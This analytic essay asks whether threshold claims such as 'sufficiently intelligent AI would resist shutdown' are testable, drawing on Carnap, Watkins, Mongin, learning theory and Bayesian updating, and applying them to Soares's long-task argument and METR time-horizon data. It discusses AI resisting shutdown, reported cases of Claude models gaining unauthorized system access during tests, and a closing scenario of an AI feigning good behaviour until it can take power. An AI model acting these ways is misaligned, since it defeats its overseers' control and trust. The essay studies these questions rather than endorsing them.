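| Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in a maze. | An AI does well on one set of tasks, such as programming. |
| They are therefore a reinforcer. | It therefore has a certain level of ability. |
| They should also strengthen lever pressing. | It should also do well on other tasks, such as planning experiments, and should resist shutdown. |
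| Separate tests show whether rats can learn to press levers. | Separate tests show whether the AI knew about the shutdown and could have prevented it. |

The third row contains two predictions, and either can fail without the other. If skill at programming didn't go with skill at anything else, there would be little point in talking about a general level of intelligence. If abilities did go together but were unrelated to resisting shutdown, intelligence would still be a useful idea, but the threshold claim would be false.

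The fourth row matters because an agent can't resist a shutdown it doesn't know about. "It didn't realize what was happening" is a fair explanation if one can check it, for example by asking the AI beforehand what a certain command does. If the AI correctly explains that the command will switch it off before it finishes its work, and how to block the command, the claim's defender can no longer use that explanation.

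Researchers could also use resistance to shutdown in one test to predict resistance in another. For example, they could pick out the AIs that resisted while writing software and predict that the same ones will resist while managing a warehouse. This isn't circular either, and the results might be very useful. But the researchers would be studying a tendency to resist shutdown, and would need a separate measure of intelligence to show that the two are related.

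### Carnap's two tests

Meehl's solution requires a definition first and then a prediction. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had shown in "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37) that a claim can have factual content even when all its parts look like definitions.

Carnap proposed giving words like "soluble" only a partial definition: if someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. He called sentences of this kind reduction sentences. This one leaves open whether things that nobody has put in water are soluble. If we instead defined a soluble thing as one that dissolves if someone puts it in water, a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water would count as soluble, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is not met.

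A single reduction sentence like this has no factual content, since it only explains how to use the word. Two of them together can have some. Suppose someone adopts the following rules for "sufficiently intelligent":

1. If an agent takes a certain set of programming tests and passes, it is sufficiently intelligent.
2. If someone tries to shut an agent down and it doesn't resist, it is not sufficiently intelligent.

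In symbols, T means that the agent takes the tests, P that it passes them, I that it is sufficiently intelligent, S that someone tries to shut it down, and R that it resists:

T → (P → I)

S → (¬R → ¬I)

Together these imply:

(T ∧ P ∧ S) → R

That is, any agent that has passed the tests will resist attempts to shut it down. This is an ordinary prediction that no longer uses the word "intelligent", and one agent that passed the tests and then accepted shutdown would contradict it.

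The second rule is the verdict "it didn't resist, so it wasn't intelligent enough". By itself, it is only a decision about how to use a word, so no observation could count against it. But someone who also accepts the first rule has to give up one of the two if an agent passes the tests and complies with a shutdown. They can give up the second, and with it the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents resist, or they can give up the first and admit that the tests don't measure the right thing, in which case the tests can't support the claim in other cases either.

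So a useful question to put to anyone who gives that verdict is what else would have shown that the agent was intelligent enough.

### Soares on long tasks

Real arguments usually mix near-definitions with factual claims. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had expected AIs with goals would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that AIs at the time were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that this and their apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact".

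He defined "wanting" by behaviour that can be observed from outside. An AI wants an outcome in this behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles, whether or not it feels any desire. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as if it did.

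His argument has three premises:

1. **Persistence:** an AI that can do long, difficult tasks in a complicated world will keep steering toward some target whatever gets in its way.
2. **Shutdown:** it will treat people's attempts to shut it down as one more thing in its way.
3. **Wrong target:** its target will not be the one that its developers intended.

Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting "almost tautological", which fits the persistence premise. By wanting, he means reliably reaching particular results despite surprises. If doing a long task means reaching a particular result despite surprises, then an AI that reliably does long tasks wants things by definition. But he also writes that an AI that did such tasks without wanting more would be a contradiction "or at least an extreme surprise". An extreme surprise, unlike a contradiction, could happen, and it would show that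 he was wrong.

The premise has some factual content because a long task can be completed without overcoming obstacles. An assembly line, for example, carries out hundreds of steps in the right order because engineers removed the obstacles in advance. Soares thinks this won't work in general because the world is too large and unpredictable. In an earlier comment he compared the problem to chess, where there are too many possible replies for anyone to write out a winning plan before the game, so a player has to keep thinking as it goes on. How much of engineering or science is like that depends on the subjects themselves, not on definitions.

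The shutdown premise doesn't follow from persistence. A builder may work through bad weather and late deliveries and still stop when the client cancels the project, because the cancellation changes the builder's goal rather than obstructing it. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to treat a cancellation as another obstacle. That may be right, but an AI that could overcome every technical problem and still stopped when asked would also satisfy his definition of wanting.

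Soares supports the wrong-target premise with an analogy to evolution. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, but the later invention of birth control showed that humans really wanted other things, such as good food and admiring friends, that used to go along with having many children. Soares expects that training will similarly give AIs a tangle of goals that match the intended ones only in familiar circumstances. He says he offers even less argument for this claim than for the first. The claim is clearly factual, because AIs could turn out to want what their developers meant them to want.

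### The debate about his argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, asked Soares for an example of a task that AIs won't be able to do until they want things. He also asked at what point, if any, Soares would change his mind. Christiano suspected the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing similar posts when AI had made research and development ten times faster.

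Defenders gave several answers. One defender quoted a test that Soares had suggested in a similar discussion. The test is to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines ought to do, and see whether it comes up with the indirect answers that researchers have proposed since, such as working out what people would want if they thought about it for longer. This test has an advantage because people could check the result without looking at how the model responds to shutdown. But it is a test of original thinking, and Soares said it was only tangentially a test of the relevant ability.

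Another defender predicted that no AI will reliably trade on its own behalf before it wants things. This prediction is less helpful because an AI that trades on its own behalf is already trying to get something, which makes the prediction close to true by definition.

A third used Christiano's own example and suggested that an AI that made research and development ten times faster by itself would certainly have to want things at least as strongly as a human does. Unlike the other two, this outcome matters in practice and can be described without mentioning wanting. Nobody has reported anything close to it yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the AI company Anthropic.

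Another commenter asked Soares for predictions that his theory makes and rival theories don't, and offered one from an opposing view. The commenter put a 70% chance on AIs being able, by December 2025, to write novels that readers liked at least as much as a random novel from an American bookstore. If AIs could do this, the commenter was 85% confident that ones as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could too.

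Someone replied that the disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that defining it precisely would take scientific discoveries nobody had made yet. The first commenter answered that a bet doesn't need a precise definition. A panel of researchers could rate how much an AI seems to want things, and the bet could be called off if they weren't sure. The commenter added that Soares had already judged that GPT-4 didn't want much, so he must have based that judgment on something. This is a good answer, and it applies to threshold claims in general, because anyone who can tell that current agents don't meet a condition should be able to use the same method to judge future ones.

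Christiano's most serious objection was that "want" changes its meaning during the argument. Language models could already suggest ways around an obstacle when asked, and could often carry them out if connected to the right tools. In that sense they already wanted things, but a user could change what they wanted by typing a different request. Arguments about dangerous AI need a sense of wanting in which people can't easily control or test what the AI wants. If long tasks require only the first kind of wanting, success at them is little evidence about whether an AI will resist shutdown.

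A defender answered that Soares was taking one step at a time, first establishing that AIs that can do long tasks want things, and then asking whether people will be able to see and control what they want. This is reasonable, but it means granting Christiano's point about what the persistence premise shows. The easier the definition of wanting is to satisfy, the more the argument depends on its other two premises.

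Christiano also thought that the persistence premise was too strong. Another commenter suggested that a company might train an AI for six-month projects by having a person judge each hour of its work. The AI might then care only about doing well in the next hour's review, even though the project moves steadily toward a distant goal. Defenders could reply that an AI trained this way would be much worse at long projects, but that is an empirical claim, and companies will find out whether it is true.

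Christiano did expect more powerful AIs to be more likely to want things. But he thought that training that rewards them across many situations would cause this, and that each new model provides evidence about it. A later review of Soares's essay accepted the connection between long tasks and wanting as obvious, but listed ways things could still go well. For example, an AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and could choose integrity when the two conflict. This is an objection to the shutdown premise but not to the persistence premise.

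### How long the tasks are now

When Soares wrote his essay, he could say that AIs were bad at long tasks. Researchers now have a measure of this, called the time horizon, that doesn't depend on whether AIs want anything or resist shutdown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

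To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the AI has a two in three chance of completing a one-hour task and a one in five chance of completing an eight-hour task.

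Time horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model already had a horizon of about 12 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

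The exact figures are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but if METR's estimates of human times were off by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AIs. On 228 tasks and 26 AIs, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who says that AIs will start to resist shutdown at a certain horizon therefore shouldn't assume that each doubling is an equal step towards it.

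These results bear on the persistence premise. Soares claimed that ability at long tasks and wanting would rise together. Ability at long tasks has risen enormously, but testing whether wanting has risen too requires a measure of it other than success at those tasks. For example, researchers could block an AI's usual method halfway through a task, or change the goal, and see what it does. If AIs did week-long tasks but gave up or drifted off task whenever something unexpected happened, that would be the extreme surprise Soares described. Some experiments do find that models' errors become less consistent over longer sequences of actions.

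A defender of Soares could object that METR's tasks aren't long in his sense. The objection is partly fair. Soares was writing about a large and surprising world, and most of the tasks in METR's earlier set were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AIs also take fewer steps than people, often writing in one go a program that a person would build gradually, so a task that takes a person a week may give an AI far fewer than a week's worth of surprises. Newsroom America reports that AIs did worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked AIs to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

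The objection would be circular if the only evidence that the tasks were too easy was that the AIs doing them didn't seem to want anything. Soares mentioned the surprising world in 2023, before these results, so he can appeal to it now. But he must then expect more wanting as AIs get better at the messier tasks, which METR has begun to measure.

### Models that went too far

In 2026 several AIs pursued their tasks much further than anyone intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which versions of its model Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings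 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

The incidents support the persistence premise, since the models got past real obstacles to reach their targets. They are also some evidence for the shutdown premise, because the models should have stopped when they saw signs that they had left the test, but didn't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one of the underlying problems as a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate case in which Claude took unauthorized actions online during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had given Claude internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation.

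But nobody was trying to shut the models down in the four cases Anthropic assessed. A model that ignores hints that it has gone too far might still obey a direct order to stop. What the testers had told the models also makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that breaks into a system it believes is imaginary might not break into a real one. A better test of the shutdown premise would give a model the same kind of task and then clearly tell it to stop.

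The incidents provide less evidence about the wrong-target premise. The models were apparently trying to do what the testers had asked, but went too far. Someone could answer that the intended target was to complete the test without harming anyone, so the models were pursuing a different one. But on that description, any harmful mistake shows that an AI had the wrong target, which brings the premise closer to being true by definition. Soares's comparison with birth control suggests the more specific claim that in new circumstances AIs will turn out to want things nobody asked for.

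The incidents also don't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four. But the search covered many kinds of transcript, and in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar, so the chance of recklessness isn't simply four in 481 million. To estimate it, one would need to know how many models had the opportunity and didn't take it.

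### "That isn't real intelligence"

People who doubt that machines are intelligent can make the same circular argument in reverse. They say that a task requires intelligence, then conclude that it doesn't once a machine has done it. This is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition, the claim that no machine is intelligent would be true whatever machines did.

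People can protect a claim about intelligence from counterevidence by using the result of a test to decide whether the test was valid. For example, someone who believes that intelligent agents resist shutdown can dismiss a compliant AI as not intelligent enough. Similarly, someone who believes that machines aren't intelligent can dismiss anything a machine achieves as not a sign of intelligence.

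But it is sometimes right to conclude that a test was bad. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that could only play chess would ever beat every human. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter accepted that he had been wrong to think chess required deep thinking. He concluded that a machine could play well without it, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

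This wasn't circular, because there was separate evidence that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. It couldn't hold a conversation or even play draughts. The same evidence also showed that Hofstadter's earlier claim was false. In the circular version, the speaker never admits to having been wrong and has no evidence against the machine's intelligence except that it is a machine.

People who believe AI is dangerous can make this second move too. One commenter who sided with Soares wrote that if language models can do impressive things without wanting anything, this mostly shows that those things are easier than they look. One way to check is to see how long the tasks take skilled people. If they take a few minutes, the commenter may be right. The claim is harder to defend for tasks that take a week, unless one can point to something that makes them easy for a machine, such as clear instructions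 and automatic scoring.

Sceptics, like anyone else, can avoid circular reasoning by choosing a test before they see the result. METR's staff, for example, have judged that AIs cannot yet design useful evaluations. A sceptic who thinks this task takes real intelligence could say so now, and would then have to count it as evidence of intelligence if an AI succeeded next year.

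## Thresholds left open, and why no observation refutes them

A claim about intelligent agents can be impossible to refute even if there is an independent test of intelligence. Suppose everyone agrees on how to score agents on a scale of intelligence, and someone claims that every agent above a certain score would resist shutdown. The threshold is open if they give neither the score nor an upper limit on it. The reasoning isn't circular, because the scores don't depend on which agents resist, but no finite number of observations could refute or prove the claim.

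### Why finite observations can't settle it

The strict form of the claim is that there is a level t such that every agent at or above t does X. Suppose that the scale has no top, and that researchers have scored some finite number of agents and recorded which of them did X. Their record can't refute the claim:

1. If some of the agents didn't do X, one of those has the highest score among them. Call that score m.
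2. Choose a value of t higher than m.
3. Every agent in the record that scored t or more did X, or else there were no such agents.
4. The record is therefore consistent with a threshold at t.

The record can't prove the claim either:

1. Whatever value of t someone proposes, the researchers have seen only finitely many agents at or above it.
2. The next agent might score higher than t and not do X.
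3. The same could be true of every higher value of t.
4. The record is therefore consistent with there being no threshold at all.

Observations can still rule out some thresholds. If an agent that scores 60 accepts shutdown, the threshold must be above 60. But it could be 61, and if another agent scores 90 and accepts shutdown, it could be 91. Similarly, even if a thousand agents that score over 90 resist shutdown, the next one might not.

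The first half of the proof works only if the scale has no maximum score. If 100 were the highest score any agent could get, and t had to be a score some agent could reach, then one agent that scored 100 and accepted shutdown would refute the claim. Many real tests have a maximum score, but a perfect score usually shows only that the agent needs a harder test.

Saying that agents above t would *probably* do X doesn't make the claim falsifiable. If nine in ten agents above the threshold would resist shutdown, a long run of compliant agents at level 60 is good evidence that the threshold is higher than 60, but not that no threshold exists.

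### Agents that people actually build

A more modest version of the claim, restricted to agents that people will actually build, is trivially true. People will build only a finite number of agents, so there will be a highest score among them. If t is higher than that score, no agent reaches it, and the claim is vacuously true, just as "every phone in this room is off" is true when the room has no phones.

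The claim could also require that at least one agent reach t. It would then be true if and only if the most intelligent agent that anyone ever builds does X. If several agents tie for first place, all of them have to do X. What the other agents do would make no difference. Nobody could tell which agent the claim was about until people had stopped building better ones.

So a threshold claim has to be about possible agents, including ones that nobody will build. Similarly, an engineer who says that a bridge would collapse under any lorry heavier than 50 tonnes is also talking about lorries that will never cross it, which is why the warning is useful to someone deciding whether to send one across. Unlike the engineer's warning, though, a claim about a "sufficiently intelligent" agent doesn't specify the threshold.

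### Haunted houses and undiscovered cures

Watkins's examples about solvents and soul-mates are what he called "all-and-some" statements, because they assert that for *every* thing of one kind there is *some* thing of another. He compared the most influential of them to the claim that a house is haunted. A ghost-watcher who hears rustling and thinks he sees something move has some support for the claim, but a quiet night doesn't refute it, because ghosts are often invisible.

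Watkins therefore called these statements "haunted-universe doctrines". One of his examples is determinism, the view that strict laws govern everything that happens. Every law that scientists discover seems to support determinism, and if an event appears to follow no law, a determinist can say that scientists haven't found the law yet. Someone who leaves the threshold open can likewise treat a compliant AI as a sign that the threshold is higher than people thought.

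A threshold claim is not itself an all-and-some statement, because "there is a level" comes before "every agent". Its denial is one:

∀t ∃a [ I(a) ≥ t ∧ ¬X(a) ]

In words, for every level there is some possible agent at or above it that doesn't do X. This has the same form as "Every substance has a solvent", with levels in place of substances and agents that don't do X in place of solvents. If researchers have never found an agent above level 90 that doesn't do X, there may still be one that nobody has built. If they have found one above every level they have tried, there may be none above the next. As Watkins pointed out, an all-and-some statement and its negation are both untestable, because anything that refuted one would verify the other.

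A critic who dismisses "Sufficiently intelligent machines would resist shutdown" as untestable can't present "However intelligent machines become, some would accept shutdown" as the scientific alternative, because observations can't refute that either. The critic can believe neither, or can make a narrower claim, such as that none of the agents tested so far resisted shutdown.

Some philosophers would have called both statements meaningless, because they held that every genuine statement is either analytic or testable. Watkins disagreed, and his argument also applies to thresholds. "Every agent that scores at least 50 resists shutdown" is testable and clearly meaningful, and it entails that there is some score at or above which every agent resists shutdown. It would be very strange if a meaningful statement entailed a meaningless one.

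Watkins also explained how untestable statements can become testable. He imagined a man searching for a cure for a disease. No number of disappointments can refute the statement "A cure exists". But if the man claims that three years of hard research will produce a cure, and it doesn't, he was wrong. He may still carry on, and Watkins thought such stubbornness sometimes did more for science than giving up. If he never loses hope, though, he believes in the cure as a matter of faith.

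In general, Watkins counted an all-and-some statement as empirical if it tells people where to look, so that they can discover the thing isn't there. He used a mermaid to show why the size of the search area matters. If there is a mermaid in some region and you search all of it, you will certainly see her. If you can only search a random tenth of it, your chance is one in ten. The chance keeps falling as the region grows, and if the region has no boundary, you have no reason to expect to see her.

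An upper limit on the threshold makes the claim refutable, as the boundary of the region does. An agent that scored 85 and accepted shutdown would refute the claim "There is a threshold no higher than 80." The person making the claim can set such a limit without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

The denial needs a different kind of limit. For example, a sceptic could claim that whenever a company builds a model that resists shutdown, its engineers can within a year train an equally capable model that doesn't. If a company tried this for a year and failed, the sceptic would be wrong.

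### Mongin's counterexample

Watkins had borrowed the solvent example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who disagreed with how Watkins used it. In his reply, *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958), Hempel pointed out that some all-and-some statements are falsifiable. He also argued that evidence can count against "Every substance has a solvent", because on his theory of confirmation, evidence can count against any statement it can support.

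A clearer counterexample came from economics. Lawrence Boland had used Watkins's argument to defend the assumption that every decision maker maximizes something, saying that its logical form made it impossible to refute. *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) showed that three choices could refute it.

Mongin took the assumption to mean that for every consumer there is a utility function V that represents the consumer's preferences among baskets of goods. Suppose a consumer prefers tea to coffee, finds coffee at least as good as juice, and finds juice at least as good as tea. Then V would have to satisfy:

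V(tea) > V(coffee) ≥ V(juice) ≥ V(tea)

This would make V(tea) greater than itself, which is impossible. So no utility function of this kind fits the consumer, and nobody needs to check the infinitely many candidates. This doesn't conflict with Shah's point about the twitching robot, because in Mongin's example utility depends only on the goods, not on the whole history of what happens.

Mongin also discusses a statement with the same order of "some" and "all" as a threshold claim, and remarks that philosophers have rarely written about that form. The example comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon:

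∃k ∀i [ yᵢ = k·xᵢ ]

Two measurements can refute the statement "there is a number k such that y = kx for every pair of measurements x and y", even though it doesn't specify k. For example, x could be the weight hanging from a spring in kilograms, and y how far the spring stretches in centimetres. If 1 kilogram stretches it by 2 centimetres, k has to be 2. If 2 kilograms stretch it by 5 centimetres, k has to be 2.5. No single k fits both measurements, so the statement is false.

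The form of a threshold claim is therefore not enough to make it irrefutable. A claim of that form can be refuted if a finite number of observations can eliminate every possible value of the unknown quantity. The first measurement of the spring eliminates every value of k except one, and the second can eliminate that one. But an agent that doesn't do X eliminates only the values of t up to its own level, and higher values always remain.

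Mongin suggested translating statements like Simon's by removing "there is" and giving the unknown quantity a name. Simon's statement becomes "y is always K times x", an ordinary generalization that everyone agrees is refutable. The same translation turns the threshold claim into "Every agent at or above T does X", but this doesn't make it refutable, because nobody can tell which agents are at or above T.

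Mongin accepted that Watkins was right about some statements, including any that involve mathematical limits. Threshold claims involve such a limit. If we write 1 for an agent that does X and 0 for one that doesn't, the claim is that the numbers converge to 1 as intelligence increases.

### Reaching the truth without knowing it

Even if no observation can settle a question, a method may eventually reach the right answer and stick to it. The philosopher Kevin Kelly and others have worked out when such methods exist. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) defines a hypothesis as verifiable in the limit if some method will eventually accept it for good when it is true, and won't when it is false. When the data are a sequence of separate observations, such a method exists if and only if the hypothesis amounts to a list of alternatives, possibly endless, each of which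 observations would eventually refute if it were false.

If levels of intelligence are whole numbers, a threshold claim meets this condition. It amounts to "Every agent at level 1 or above does X, or every agent at level 2 or above does X", and so on. Each of these alternatives can be refuted by a single exception.

An investigator can believe that there is a threshold unless the latest agent is an exception more intelligent than all the earlier exceptions, and in that case suspend judgment until the next agent arrives. If the threshold is at level 7, exceptions can occur only at levels 1 to 6, so the investigator will suspend judgment at most six times and then believe in the threshold permanently. If there is no threshold, more intelligent exceptions will keep turning up, and the investigator will keep having to suspend judgment.

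Someone using this method would never know that no further reason for doubt would arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes this point with a remark it attributes to William James, that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

It would be better to have a method that settled on "yes" if there was a threshold and on "no" if there wasn't, but this is impossible. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, explain why with a question from physics that has the same structure, whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. Applied to thresholds, their argument imagines a demon that chooses which agents a researcher sees:

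1. The demon shows the researcher more and more intelligent agents that don't do X, until the researcher concludes that there is no threshold.
2. It then shows only agents that do X, until the researcher concludes that there is a threshold.
3. It then goes back to showing more intelligent exceptions, and so on.

The demon can defeat any method the researcher uses. If the researcher settles on "There is a threshold", the demon keeps producing exceptions, so there is no threshold. If the researcher settles on "There is no threshold", the demon stops producing exceptions, so there is one. If the researcher keeps changing their mind, they never reach an answer.

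The denial of a threshold claim therefore isn't even verifiable in the limit, because a method that verified it could be combined with the one above to settle the question either way. So although finite observations can't settle either statement, someone who believes the claim is in a slightly better position than someone who denies it.

Extra assumptions can help us choose between unfalsifiable claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a choice between "All but finitely many swans are white" and "All but finitely many swans are black". Neither is falsifiable, because any number of swans of the other color could be exceptions. But if we know that one of the claims is true, we can find out which in the long run by going with the color of a clear majority of the swans seen so far.

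Similarly, suppose we know that either all agents above some level of intelligence resist shutdown or all agents above some level accept it. Then we can believe whichever claim fits the most intelligent agent built so far. As long as researchers keep building more intelligent agents, they will eventually pass that level, and from then on this rule will always give the right answer. The assumption may be false, though, because there could be agents of both kinds at every level.

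These results also assume that any exceptions will eventually turn up. Schulte and Juhl state this assumption for swans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* describes a similar one, that the data will eventually cover every individual case. This is a lot to assume about possible agents, because if the only compliant agents above some level had a design that no company ever tried, nobody would see them.

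A well-known objection to this approach is that being right in the long run is compatible with believing anything in the short run. A researcher could ignore the first million agents and still get the right answer eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia's reply is that researchers should also use a method that makes them change their minds as few times as possible, which often determines what they should believe now. For example, someone who has seen only black ravens should either believe that all ravens are black or have no opinion.

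This reply doesn't work for open thresholds. It requires a question that some method can answer with a limited number of changes of mind. The question about ravens needs only one, but the demon can make a researcher studying the question about thresholds change their mind any number of times. Even if we assume that agents above some level are all alike, there is no limit to how many times a new most intelligent agent could support the opposite answer from the previous one before researchers reached that level.

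### How much a Bayesian learns

Bayesians express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, so they can count an observation as evidence against a claim even if it doesn't refute the claim.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to be at any level from 1 to 10. Researchers then test an agent at each level from 1 to 6, and none of them does X. If there is no threshold, this is no surprise. If there is one, it has to be at level 7, 8, 9 or 10, and the chance of that was 40%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a threshold exists is now:

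(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29%

This calculation assumes that agents below a threshold are as likely to do X as agents in a world without one. Under the strict form of the claim, only the level 6 agent's failure to do X affects the result, because it already rules out every threshold from 1 to 6.

Now suppose that the threshold, if it exists, is equally likely to be at any level from 1 to 100. The chance that it would be above 6 was then 94%, so the probability that it exists falls only from 50% to about 48%. The same evidence has much less effect because the person thought the threshold was unlikely to be in the first six levels.

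A problem about a lost letter in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) has the same structure. There is an 80% chance that an assistant has put the letter in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. The chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven.

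Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* explains this by adding two imaginary locked drawers to the desk, one of which holds the letter if the real desk doesn't. That makes ten equally likely drawers, eight of which you can open. After you have opened four without finding the letter, six are left, and you can open four of those, so the chance that it's in the real desk is four in six.

If a threshold has a 50% chance of existing somewhere from level 1 to level 10, ten imaginary levels can represent the case where there is none. After six failures, four real levels remain out of 14, so the chance that the threshold exists is 4/14, or about 29%. With 100 real levels and 100 imaginary ones, six failures leave 94 real levels out of 194, and the chance is about 48%.

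Each failure raises the chance that the letter is in the *next* drawer, even though it lowers the chance that the letter is in the desk at all. In the example with ten levels, the chance that the threshold is at level 1 starts at 5%. After six failures, the chance that it is at level 7 is 1/14, or about 7%. Falk and colleagues compare this to police searching a neighbourhood for an escaped prisoner. The police are right to become more alert with each house they search without finding him, although he is less and less likely to be in the neighbourhood. So someone can consistently become less confident that a threshold exists and more worried about the next model than they were about the last one.

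This doesn't apply to someone who was certain from the start. Falk and colleagues discuss a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. Every time he smashes one and finds nothing, he becomes more confident about each one left. Someone certain that a threshold exists will similarly take every failure as evidence about where it is, never as a reason to doubt that it exists.

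### Thresholds with no upper limit

Both of these examples had a highest possible level, so ten or a hundred failures would have refuted the claim. If there is no highest level, a Bayesian has to spread the probability over infinitely many levels. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so they can't all be equal, and high enough levels have to get very little. For example, level 1 could get half of the probability, level 2 a quarter, level 3 an eighth, and so on.

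| Where the threshold is, if it exists | Chance that it is above level 6 | Probability that it exists after six failures |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10 | 40% | 29% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 | 94% | 48% |
| Half the probability on level 1, a quarter on level 2, and so on for ever | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The last row shows that having no upper limit doesn't by itself protect a claim from evidence. Enough failures would bring its probability as close to zero as one likes, though no finite number would bring it all the way. This holds however the probability is spread across levels, as long as the spread is fixed, but it may take a very long time if most of the probability is on high levels. Open thresholds are hard to test in practice because people rarely say how they spread the probability.

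*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) describes a related theorem, which says that a Bayesian who watches an endless series of coin flips expects, with probability one, to find out the truth about any hypothesis about them. One such hypothesis is "From some point on, every flip is heads", which has the form of a threshold claim. The demon can still defeat a Bayesian, but the Bayesian gives zero probability to the sequences of flips on which this would happen. The philosopher Gordon Belot has criticized this as immodest.

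### Moving the threshold after each failure

Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that a threshold exists at one of levels 1 to 10. After a failure at level 1, they say the threshold, if it exists, is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 11. After a failure at level 2, they say 3 to 12, and so on. Each failure lowers their probability that the threshold exists, but by increasingly less than it should. After six failures they are at 35% instead of 29%. After ten they are at 26%, though their original estimate implies zero.

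This breaks their original commitment that the threshold couldn't be above level 10, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. If they also reset the probability to 50% after each failure, because the next ten levels look as promising as the last ten did, nothing that happens will change their mind.

The numbers themselves can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone could have said at the start that, if there is a threshold, each level has a one in ten chance of being the right one, given that none of the lower ones was. Following Bayes' rule, this person would also be at 35% after six failures and 26% after ten. The difference is that they said in advance that they didn't expect to be sure after ten levels.

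It can also be reasonable to change the estimate of an agent's intelligence. For example, researchers might discover that the agents had seen the test questions before, so their scores were too high. An agent that seemed to be at level 6 might really be at level 3, and its failure to do X would then rule out fewer levels. But this change needs evidence besides the agent's failure to do X, or the reasoning becomes circular.

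The same calculations apply if X is something good. An optimist who thinks sufficiently intelligent machines become benevolent can respond to every selfish machine by raising the threshold, and can be held to an earlier estimate in the same way.

Evidence can also support an open threshold claim indirectly, through a theory. Watkins mentions that the philosopher Karl Popper looked for scientific hypotheses that merely asserted that something existed somewhere. The only ones he found, such as "There exists an element of the atomic number 72", were parts of larger testable theories.

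A theory of how agents choose their actions could do the same for a threshold. If it correctly predicted what weaker agents did in many different situations, and also implied that all agents above some level would resist shutdown, that would be a reason to believe the threshold exists even if nobody could yet say where it was. Without such a theory, or at least a committed estimate of where the threshold lies, observing compliant agents can do little to show whether the claim is true. That is a good reason not to be confident in the claim, but it doesn't make it false or meaningless.

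## Claims that good behaviour so far proves nothing

Some threshold claims come with a reason why a capable agent would appear not to do X. Suppose someone claims that a sufficiently intelligent AI would try to take power from people, but that it would expect people to stop it if they found out, so it would behave well until they no longer could. If an AI then behaves perfectly in a thousand tests, the person making the claim can reply that a dangerous AI would have done the same.

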